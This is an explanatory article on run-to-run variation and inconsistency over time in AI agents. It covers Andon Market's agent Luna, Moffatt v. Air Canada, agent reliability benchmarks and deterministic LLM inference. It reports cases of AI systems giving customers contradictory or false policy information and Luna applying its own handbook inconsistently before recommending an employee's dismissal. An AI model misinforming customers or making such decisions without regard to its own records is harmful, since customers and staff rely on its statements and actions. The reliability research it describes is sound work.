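# Keeping an AI agent's outputs consistent across repeated runs in long business tasks

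## How repeated runs of an AI agent come to disagree

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it use tools, such as an email account or a payment card, and act over many steps. Businesses have started to give agents work that lasts for weeks or months, and the results are not always consistent. An agent may draw a company's logo one way in April and another way in May, quote different return policies to two customers, or reverse a decision that no longer appears in the text it works from. Two copies of the same agent may also produce different results when given the same task on the same morning.

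Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, has shown several of these failures in public. Its operator, Andon Labs, is a startup that tests agents by having them run real businesses, and it had already run a vending shop with Anthropic called Project Vend. For Andon Market, it signed a three-year lease, then gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and the instruction to make a profit. The shop opened on April 1, 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026). PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* dates the company's launch post to April 9. In that post, *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Andon Labs says Luna picked the products, designed the branding, hired the staff and commissioned a mural. A post under Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, lists the agent's tools: a bank account, purchasing,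 inventory and sales data, email, Slack, a phone system, the website, and hiring and scheduling.

### The logo

Luna's logo is a moon with a simple smiling face. SFist, citing a Business Insider report, wrote in April that the agent had struggled to reproduce the logo consistently. In August, The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* added that every version, on the merchandise and on the mural, was slightly different. Neither outlet gives a cause, the number of versions or a measure of how much they differed.

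The rest is inference, some of it fairly safe. According to SFist, Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which outputs text. To make a picture, it has to send a written description to an image generator or write drawing code, and repeating either step tends to produce a different drawing. If Luna had saved one file and sent it to every printer, the shirts and mugs should have matched. So Luna probably had the face drawn more than once, either because it had not stored an approved file or because it did not fetch the one it had.

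The mural is weaker evidence because a muralist painted it by hand, and a hand-painted face would differ a little from a printed one even if the painter had used the right file. Suppliers also redraw artwork to suit their machines. Andon Labs' record of the agent's tool calls would show whether the agent attached the same file to each order.

### How a model picks its words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a text and computes a score for every token that could come next. The program around it turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in for the next round. Usually the pick is random, weighted by the probabilities. This is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of picking that token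 is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens.

Suppose an agent writing to a customer has written "You can return this candle within" and has three possible continuations, "30", "14" and "60" days, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so two attempts at the sentence would agree about half the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the likeliest answer rises to 87%, and two attempts agree about 77% of the time. At zero, the program always takes the likeliest token, so it writes "30" every time, even if the shop's policy is different.

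If adding the shop's written policy to the model's context raised the score of "30" from 2 to 10, a wrong number would come out only about once in 6,000 attempts, even at a temperature of 1. These figures are invented, but sampling really does the most damage where the model has little to go on. A clear record leaves the model less to decide, provided that the model gives the record weight.

Sampling matters more in an agent than in a chatbot that answers one question, because each pick becomes part of the input to the next. For example, a different word in a search query brings back different suppliers with different prices, and the two runs are then working on different problems. Most such differences are harmless, such as two polite emails that say the same thing in different words. But sampling works the same way whether the choice is between two harmless wordings or between 30 days and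 14 days.

### What a new session contains

Training sets a model's internal numbers, and ordinary use does not change them, so any information the model has about the shop it is running must be in the text it receives at that moment, called the context. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. A session is one continuous stretch of work on one context. A new session's context contains only what the program puts there, which is standing instructions and perhaps a summary of earlier work, some files or search results. Last week's conversation has no effect unless the program includes some of it.

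The same thing can happen in the middle of a session. A shop generates more text in a few months than comfortably fits in the model's context window, so programs drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary. Any detail the summary leaves out is no longer in the context. The file it came from may still be in storage, but the agent has to search for it, and something in the current context has to prompt that search.

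Large agent systems may also have several sessions open at once. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that handles hiring at a café run by Andon Labs. In designs of this kind, the lead agent hands jobs to sub-agents, which typically have separate contexts. If one sub-agent changes a price, the others do not have the new price until the program passes it on.

### Two ways of disagreeing

A run is one execution of an agent on a task, from start to finish. Run-to-run variation means differences between runs that start from the same input. For example, an agent might be given the same customer email about a broken mug ten times, with the same files and instructions, and offer a refund in eight runs and store credit in two. In ordinary business the agent would handle the email once, so nobody would notice the variation unless they repeated the task on purpose.

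Inconsistency over time occurs when an agent's output conflicts with something it produced earlier in the same long task. For example, in a single run, an agent might tell one customer on Monday that returns are open for 30 days and tell another on Thursday that the limit is 14 days. Customers can see the conflict by comparing their emails.

Removing the variation between runs would not necessarily remove the conflict between Monday and Thursday. A perfectly repeatable agent gives the same output for the same input, but Thursday's input differs from Monday's because the customer and the question are different, and three more days of work have been added to the context or cut from it. The agent could therefore contradict itself on Thursday, and it would do so identically in every repetition of the week. An agent can also vary between runs while staying consistent within each one. For example,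 it might settle on a different return period in each of ten runs, but write down its first choice each time and copy it from then on.

Luna's logo is a case of inconsistency over time, since all the versions belong to one long task, but it may also involve run-to-run variation. If the agent sent an image generator the same description each time, every drawing was in effect a repeated run of the generator, and random choices in the generator made the faces differ. In that case, a saved file would have fixed the problem, as would a generator that always drew the same image from the same description. If the agent worded the description differently each time, such a generator would not have helped.

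### Assets, messages and decisions

Repeated runs can disagree about roughly three kinds of things, and the harm differs for each. Assets are finished objects that a business reuses, such as a logo, a price list or a contract template. Andon Market advertises shirts, canvas bags and mugs with "the Andon moon" on them. A small difference between two moons doesn't mislead customers about what they are buying, but a printed mug can't be corrected, and a brand depends on people recognising the same mark.

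An agent can be inconsistent in what it tells people. The agent's shop has no price tags, so customers phone to ask what things cost. The Shop! Association, relaying a New York Times visit, reports that the answer for a white mug with the smiling face was $28. If the next caller heard a different price, neither customer would know. The Next Web recounts that John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, spent about two weeks emailing the shop to buy two mugs. Payment links failed, and some of the instructions they received contradicted each other.

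British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled on a conflict of this sort in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It also linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims for trips already taken. Moffatt relied on the reply, flew and applied for the money, but the airline refused. The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had suggested that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, and that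 Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

The decision is good evidence of what a contradiction can cost, but not of how one arises. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and in 2022 it may well have been a scripted system with no language model, so sampling may have had nothing to do with the error. The facts do establish that having a correct, published policy did not prevent the chatbot from contradicting it, even in a reply that linked to the policy.

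Decisions are the hardest group to check, because a change of mind is sometimes right. At Andon Market, an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a handbook that required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and said further lateness could lead to dismissal. TechFeed, summarising a report in The Decoder, says Luna wrote it six days before the hire. It adds that Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass, so Luna treated the same conduct differently under the same rule.

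Andon Labs, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), explained that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. The company's staff had to ask for "a deep memory search" before the agent took the rules into account. The handbook must therefore have been in storage all along, and missing only from the context Luna had when dealing with each late arrival.

Luna's next recommendation also depended on the context. It first recommended a formal warning, as Scottish Legal News reported in *And finally… misanthropic*, but changed this to dismissal after an Andon Labs staff member pointed out that there had been earlier warnings. The Next Web reported that Luna had issued those warnings itself. Staff at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A careful human manager who learned of earlier warnings might well have made the same change, although a count of reversals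 would record it as an inconsistency. The fault was in the first recommendation, which apparently took no account of the agent's own past actions.

Andon Labs also gave the case to older models and to models from other companies. The Star reported that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. This is evidence that the choice of model affects the decision. The Star did not report how many times each model was asked, so the comparison doesn't show how often the same model would reach a different verdict if asked again.

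### Where the differences come from

Five causes account for most of these cases:

- Random sampling can pick a different token at any step, and later steps build on that pick.
- Small numerical differences on the server can tip a near-tie between two tokens, even at a temperature of zero.
- The model itself may change during a long task, as may have happened at Andon Market, where SFist named Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April and The Star named Claude Opus 4.8 in August (The Next Web still had Sonnet 4.6).
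- Ambiguous instructions, such as "offer something fair", leave room for several acceptable readings, and two runs can settle on different ones.
- Where there is no stored artifact, meaning a saved work product such as a logo file or a decision record, the agent has nothing to return to and makes the thing again.

The missing file explains why a second drawing of a moon was needed at all, while randomness, servers, new models and vague instructions explain why it differs from the first. People who build and run agents disagree mainly about which of these causes deserves the most effort, and their proposals fall into five views.

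Some engineers want to make the model's computation exactly repeatable, so that the same input always gives the same output. Others accept the randomness, take several samples of each answer and keep the most common one. A third approach, modeled on regulated industries such as drug manufacturing, requires the agent to copy whatever it sends out from approved master documents. A fourth is to record the agent's work, so that a program can return an earlier result or re-execute an earlier run without calling the model again. Others hold that variation in method is harmless as long as a person or program checks every result against the task's requirements.

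## Measuring repeatability, and how much current agents vary

Most tests of AI agents run each task once and report the share that succeeded. That number is of limited use to a business that plans to leave an agent unsupervised for weeks, because the agent will get the same kind of request many times and one success doesn't guarantee the next. Researchers have to run the same task repeatedly to find out how often the agent would succeed again.

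### Passing once and passing every time

Most of this work uses two measures whose names are easy to confuse. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. It became standard in tests of code-writing models, where a programmer can generate several programs and keep one that works. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k runs succeed. It comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. It suits that setting better because eight customers with the same problem each get only one answer, so all eight runs need to succeed.

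If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the agent's overall score is the average over tasks. Take an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task. It passes eight runs in a row with probability 0.9^8, or 43%. Now suppose instead that it always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 90%, but pass^8 is the average of 100% and 0.8^8 (about 17%), which comes to 58%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, and its pass^8 is 90% as well.

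A shop owner should much prefer the agent with the fixed failures, because a few trials will show which kind of task always fails, and the owner can give that kind to a person. If every task fails one time in ten, there is no particular kind to reassign. The problem gets worse with volume. An agent that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of answering a hundred customers in a row correctly.

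Testers have to estimate these probabilities from a handful of runs, and raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) counts combinations instead. If c of n runs succeeded, its estimate of pass^k is C(c,k) / C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With five successes in six runs, 5 of the 15 possible groups of four contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%, whereas raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%.

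### Scoring consistency apart from success

A low pass^k can mean that an agent varies or simply that it can't do the task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to separate the two. The group works at Princeton and borrowed its approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat variation as a fault in its own right. Its measure of outcome consistency is

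C_out = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. The paper's own example is an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two, with the same customer and the same policy. That task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

The three imaginary agents compare as follows:

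| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 100% (rounded) | 43% | 0.64 |
| Always succeeds on half its tasks, 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | 100% (rounded) | 58% | 0.68 |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

An agent that fails at everything would also score 1.00 for outcome consistency, so the measure makes sense only next to the success rate. It also runs a little high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, as in the Princeton study, the agent with a 90% chance everywhere would score 0.71 on average, and one that succeeded half the time at random would score 0.2 instead of 0. (The version of the paper for the ICML conference, which has the formula above, corrects a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation in an earlier preprint.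 Scores quoted from the preprint are best ignored.)

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes, so the group also compares trajectories, the sequences of actions an agent takes. The first of its two measures uses only how often each type of action occurs. For each pair of runs, the group computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies. This is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. Consistency is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs. The second measure accounts for order. For each pair, the group counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. Consistency is again 1 minus the average.

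Suppose that in one run an agent searches the returns policy, looks up the order, issues a refund and emails the customer. In a second run it looks up the order before it searches the policy. Both runs use each action once, so the frequency score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of four, so the order score is 0.5, and the average of the two scores is 0.75. A third run skips the policy search. Compared with the first run, it scores about 0.86 on frequency and 0.75 on order, for a higher average of about 0.81. A shop owner would worry about the skipped policy check but not about the swap, so someone has to look at which actions differed as well as at the trajectory score.

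Resource consistency covers time, money and the number of calls to tools or models. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and raise e to the negative of that average. If the standard deviation is, on average, half the mean, the score is e^−0.5, or 0.61. The two trajectory scores are averaged into one, and the overall consistency score is the unweighted average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores.

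### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to May 2026. They used two sets of tasks, the first of which was GAIA, with 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The second came from τ-bench's airline tasks, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26. Each model attempted each task five times.

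The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which removes random sampling. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had no such setting, so they ran with their makers' defaults. The paper attributes the variation that remained at temperature zero to numerical differences on the servers, which are probably part of the cause. Some of the variation may also have come from the tests themselves, because the agents working on GAIA read live web pages, which change, and the simulated customer in τ-bench can reply differently from run to run.

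Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and the newest models were not reliably better on both sets of tasks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. That measure also covers robustness to disturbances and how well an agent predicts its own success. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The paper suggests that τ-bench's narrow set of possible actions makes it easier for agents to behave consistently. If that's right, the GAIA result is more relevant to a shop like Andon Market, because much of Luna's work there, such as hiring people and commissioning a mural, is closer to GAIA's open-ended tasks than to τ-bench tasks like rebooking a flight.

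The agents mostly chose similar types of action in each run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, and so more ways to vary between runs. Smaller models may also fail the same tasks every time, which the formula scores as perfect consistency. The results by difficulty fit this second explanation, since some models became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, which the paper attributes to low accuracy. Consistency therefore isn't a good reason to choose a smaller model unless it also completes its tasks.

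The group also had a model rephrase the instructions, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and compared accuracy before and after. Some models lost a lot of accuracy and others hardly any, but most still performed well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors. Two customers with the same problem will rarely write the same email, so for a shop the rephrasing test is arguably closer to real use than repeating identical instructions.

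Princeton also keeps a public dashboard for this work. Its findings page, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, still describes outcome and resource consistency as low. It reports that consistency has improved little, while models have become better at estimating their own chances of success, and it suggests that developers are not yet training for consistency. Several new generations of models have come out since May 2026, so these conclusions may be out of date for the best of them.

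### A documentation assistant asked everything ten times

Benchmarks are artificial, so results from a system in use are more useful here. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) of Adobe studied a working assistant that answers questions about software products. The assistant decides what to search for in the documentation, how many searches to run at once and when to stop. The researchers asked it each of 739 questions ten times, with the model, tools, documents and settings fixed. Each question had a known page that answers it.

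The assistant found the right page for 61.5% of the questions in an average run. It found the page in at least one of ten runs for 69.4% of the questions, and in all ten for 50.9%. The 18.5-point difference represents about 137 questions for which it found the page in some runs but not others. The figures imply that it found the page a little over half the time on those questions.

That is a lot of variation, but it came from fewer than a fifth of the questions. The assistant found the right page in all ten runs for half of the questions and in none of the runs for another 31%, so most questions behaved like the tasks of the agent with fixed failures. If every question had had the same 61.5% chance, the assistant would have found the right page in all ten runs for less than 1% of them. Someone who ran this assistant could list the unstable questions after one such test and write fixed answers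 for them.

The study also compared the answers themselves. Ten runs give 45 pairs of answers per question. The pairs averaged 0.90 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, but only 0.49 on BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases. So the assistant mostly gave the same answer in different words, but a judge model rated 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total, as not equivalent.

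For those pairs the researchers looked for the first step at which the two runs did something different:

| First difference between the two runs | Share of non-equivalent pairs |
|---|---|
| Searches: their number, type or content | 43.9% |
| Only the final answer | 18.0% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| Extra steps in one run | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
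| Other | 3.0% |

The largest category, at 20.1% of the pairs, was a difference in the number of searches in the first round. For example, when asked about reporting on usage in one product, the assistant ran four searches in one run and three in another. Gupta and colleagues conclude that inconsistency arises mainly in planning the search. They suggest that a developer could set a fixed number of searches for each question, but they haven't tested this. They excluded the pairs that agreed, so their results don't show how often runs with the same answer also began with different numbers of searches. If that was common too, the number of searches may not be what made the answers differ. And because the method attributes each disagreement to the first difference between the runs, it can count a harmless early difference instead of a serious later one.

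The most worrying pairs are the 1,454 that differed only in the final answer. In 185 of them, the two answers contradicted each other on a fact. Asked what a development sandbox is, the assistant said in one run that production sandboxes "cannot be reset" and in another that they can be, with caution. A similarity score may miss this because the two sentences are nearly the same. The figure of 185 is a minimum, since the researchers didn't check the other 6,600 or so pairs for contradictions.

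Letting the assistant plan its own searches not only added variation but also left more of its claims unsupported by the documents. A simpler version that searched once and then answered found the right page just as often, in 61.8% of cases. Its answers were much less complete, but the judge rated 95.7% of its claims as supported, compared with 82.9% when the assistant planned its own searches.

How much answers vary also depends on what the question asks for. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. Answers to factual questions, such as the paper's publication reference, had an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.55 for questions that asked for an explanation or a justification. The test covered only one model and one paper, and two explanations can differ in wording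 and both be right. Still, this gap is expected, since the model could copy the facts from the paper but had to compose the explanations.

### Steady averages

An agent's success rate can stay nearly the same across runs even when some tasks succeed in one run and fail in another. *SWE-Doctor* (2026), which presents an agent for fixing software bugs, reports five runs on the same 50 problems from real software projects. The agent solved 54.0% on average, with a standard deviation of only 2.0 percentage points, or one problem. The paper describes this as stable, but the agent solved 35 of the problems at least once and only 20 every time, so 15 succeeded in some runs and failed in others. An older agent in the same comparison, mini-SWE-agent, had a standard deviation of 2.2 points and inconsistent results on 17 problems. Both agents' success rates stayed steady because, from run to run, they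 gained about as many problems as they lost.

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) is a test that tracks gains and losses question by question. An agent can answer each of its 200 multiple-choice questions by setting up a simulation, running it and reading off a number. The simulations run in PHREEQC, a program that models the chemistry of underground water. PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so any variation between runs comes from the agent.

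GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both scored 54.0% on their first run, but GPT-5.1 varied more when the test was repeated. In three more runs, GPT-5.2 scored between 54.5% and 56%, while GPT-5.1 scored 49%, 55.5% and 48%.

The researchers also compared each model's answers with and without the simulator. GPT-5.2's score rose from 27.5% to 54.0% with the tool. It gained 77 questions that it had got wrong without the tool, lost 24 that it had got right, and answered 31 correctly both times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 104 and lost 10. For a business that gives its agent a new tool or model, this question-by-question comparison is the one to make, because customers will notice if requests that used to work stop working, even if the average score rises.

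The losses are less alarming than they look, though, because most of GPT-5.2's correct answers without the simulator may have been lucky guesses. It scored 27.5%, and guessing among four options gets 25%. With the simulator, it got 56% of those questions right again, about the same as its 54% success rate over all the questions, as one would expect if the earlier answers had been guesses. These figures also compare two different set-ups, so they show that an average can hide changes in individual results, but not how often the same agent's results change when the set-up stays the same. The bug-fixing runs are better evidence for that.

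### Easy questions, repeated and reworded

The most recent figures come from Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). The exam has 544 easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that might change names or reorder clauses. Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

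| Model | Average | Right at least once in four tries | Right four times in four | All 16 in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The paper emphasises the last column, where even the best model misses about one family in thirteen. The two middle columns are better for judging run-to-run variation because they are based on repeats of an identical question. The gap between them is 0.4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading model, which gets nearly every question right every time and fails the few others almost every time. The gap is 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. Across all 18 models, about half of the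 shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed.

On short, easy questions, the best current model hardly varies, even with ordinary sampling settings rather than a temperature of zero. This differs markedly from the Princeton study's results, and here small models vary more than large ones. The two results are compatible because an agent scoring near 100% has little room to vary, while Princeton's tasks are harder and take many steps, each of which can send a run in a new direction.

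Thinking for longer also helped. Claude Sonnet 5.5's gap between the middle columns shrank from 15 points at low effort to about 5 at the highest setting. Most of the improvement was on text and symbols. Pictures, which improved less, caused 73% of all wrong answers.

When a model failed one of the four variants in a question family, it was only slightly more likely to fail the other three. Models from different companies also tended to fail the same variant. This suggests that particular wordings or images cause failures even when the model has the ability being tested. An agent could therefore answer one customer correctly on every run but answer another customer's nearly identical question wrongly every time.

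The scores don't show how often models fail at everyday work. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had failed, which makes the test harder than a sample of ordinary requests. The models had no tools and answered in a single turn, so the test doesn't capture errors that build up over many steps. A perfect record over 16 attempts is also a high bar for anyone. People who tried the original questions just once, without a calculator, got 90.8% right.

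### Week one and week six

Nearly all of these measurements repeat a short task from a fresh start. The Princeton group stopped each attempt after ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench, and writes that existing benchmarks test episodes lasting minutes. The documentation assistant answered each question with no memory of having answered it before. This design is right for measuring run-to-run variation, but it can't show whether an agent's work in its sixth week is consistent with its work in the first.

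An agent could score high on the measures above and still constantly contradict itself. If it contradicted on Thursday what it said on Monday, and did so in the same way every time the week was repeated, it would score 1 for both outcome and trajectory consistency.

In engineering, reliability has always involved time. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) define it as performing the intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions. They argue that an average benchmark score measures capability and can't show how dependably a system performs over a period. They add that when the model, instructions or tools change, the evidence goes out of date and the affected parts need retesting. On that view, any April test of Luna would have been out of date by August if the shop had switched models, as the press reports suggest.

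The tests are also limited in what they check. τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so an agent can make the right booking, tell the customer something false about it and still pass. Most of the tests also need an answer key, which some tasks don't have. For example, no particular moon is correct for Andon Market's logo, so a second moon is wrong only because it differs from the first.

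A test of consistency over time would have to collect every price, deadline, promise, logo file and decision that an agent produced and compare each one with what came before. It would also need a list of approved changes, so that it didn't count an approved new price as a mistake. The result could be a rate, such as contradictions per thousand messages, which an owner could track from week to week. Some tests run for long enough, such as Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, but its main score is money. None of the studies above reports a count of contradictions over weeks of work.

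## The case for making the model's computation repeat exactly

Engineers who want exact repetition argue from ordinary software practice. When a program fails, a programmer reruns it on the same input to reproduce the failure, then changes one thing and checks whether the failure is gone. This routine doesn't work if the program may behave differently on the second run. A test can also pass one day and fail the next with no change to the software, and an auditor who reruns a past decision may get a different one. They conclude that nobody can properly debug, test or audit a system whose runs can't be repeated exactly, so randomness should be removed at its source.

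The best-known statement of this view is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues at the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They object to dismissing small numerical differences on the grounds that language models are random anyway, an attitude they call "defeatism".

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) apply the argument to finance, with examples such as a bank that uses a model to assess credit. The bank has to show regulators that identical customer profiles produce identical decisions, and an examiner may ask it to reproduce a decision months or years later. Khatchadourian and Franco treat repeatability as a governance requirement, which a bank has to meet even if more varied output would make the model more capable.

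### What a seed fixes

Computers usually produce random numbers from a formula that starts with a number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang, a widely used program for running language models on one's own servers, can add a random amount to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. SGLang computes those amounts from the seed, so they are the same when the request is repeated.

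In the shop's reply about candle returns, "30", "14" and "60" days had scores of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1. If the seed produces the amounts 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4, adding them to the scores gives totals of 2.2, 2.5 and 0.4. The agent therefore writes "14", and it will do so whenever someone repeats the request with that seed, even if the shop's policy is 30 days.

A seed fixes only the random amounts. If the next customer words the question differently and the score of "30" rises to 2.4, the top two totals become 2.6 and 2.5, and the same seed now gives "30". The seed also doesn't prevent differences caused by a new model version or a web page that has changed since yesterday. Even when the request is identical, the scores themselves can differ slightly between two runs, and the seed doesn't prevent that either.

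### Why temperature zero still varies

Even at a temperature of zero, when there are no random amounts to add, a model's output often varies between runs. This is because computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real formats keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

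A language model computes its scores through many long sums, which run on graphics chips (GPUs) with many cores working at once. To save time, the server processes requests from several users together in a batch. A large batch has enough work for each core to do whole sums, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. This changes the order of addition, which changes the last digits of the scores. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user cannot see or control.

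A server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would repeat its computation exactly. It appears random to each user because the other users' requests keep changing. Many engineers had instead blamed cores finishing in an unpredictable order, with the chip adding their results as they arrive, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that an ordinary pass through a language model uses no operations of that kind. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on a GPU, gave results that were identical down to the last bit.

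A difference in the last digit matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, but a long answer contains many token choices where this can happen. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on an SGLang server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

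All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This difference was harmless, because Queens is in New York City. Those eight answers can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later on. The lab counted different texts and did not check how many disagreed on a fact.

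The lab then replaced the operations that depended on batch size with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. Three kinds of operation needed replacing:

- Normalization rescales a list of numbers by their typical size. The new version gives each list to one core whatever the size of the batch, and accepts that some cores will be idle when the batch is small.
- Matrix multiplication normally switches between methods to suit the size of the batch. The new version uses one method for every size, which makes it about 20% slower than the standard software.
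- Attention combines information from all the earlier tokens, so its sums grow with the text and the chip has to split them. The usual software chooses the number of pieces to keep the chip busy, so it might cut 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250. The new version fixes the size of a piece instead. With a size of 256, it always cuts 1,000 tokens into three full pieces and one of 232.

Repeatability made the server slower. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with the usual software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. A better attention operation cut that to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the usual software.

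### What exact repetition costs now

Within weeks, SGLang added a deterministic mode that uses the lab's operations. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster of its three attention programs, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM, another widely used server program, has a similar mode. Its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the mode as a beta version. Both modes also work at temperatures above zero if the developer supplies a seed, so the developer can keep varied output and still repeat any particular answer.

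The slowdown is much greater on larger systems. Xin and colleagues tested models of 30 and 70 billion parameters, each spread over four GPUs, and found that the two deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the ordinary settings. On a shared server, a single request that needs exact repetition can also force every request in its batch through slower operations, according to *LLM-42* (2026). In one test, this cut the server's output by 56%.

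Several newer designs try to avoid this. *LLM-42* proposes generating tokens the fast way, then checking them and going back wherever the check gives a different token. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard operations and fixes the shape of the batch, so its size stays the same even when the other users' texts change. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast operations are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server switches between operations as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices in advance. It takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary settings, but an operator has to tune it for each kind of traffic. With settings meant for another kind, it can take about four times as long.

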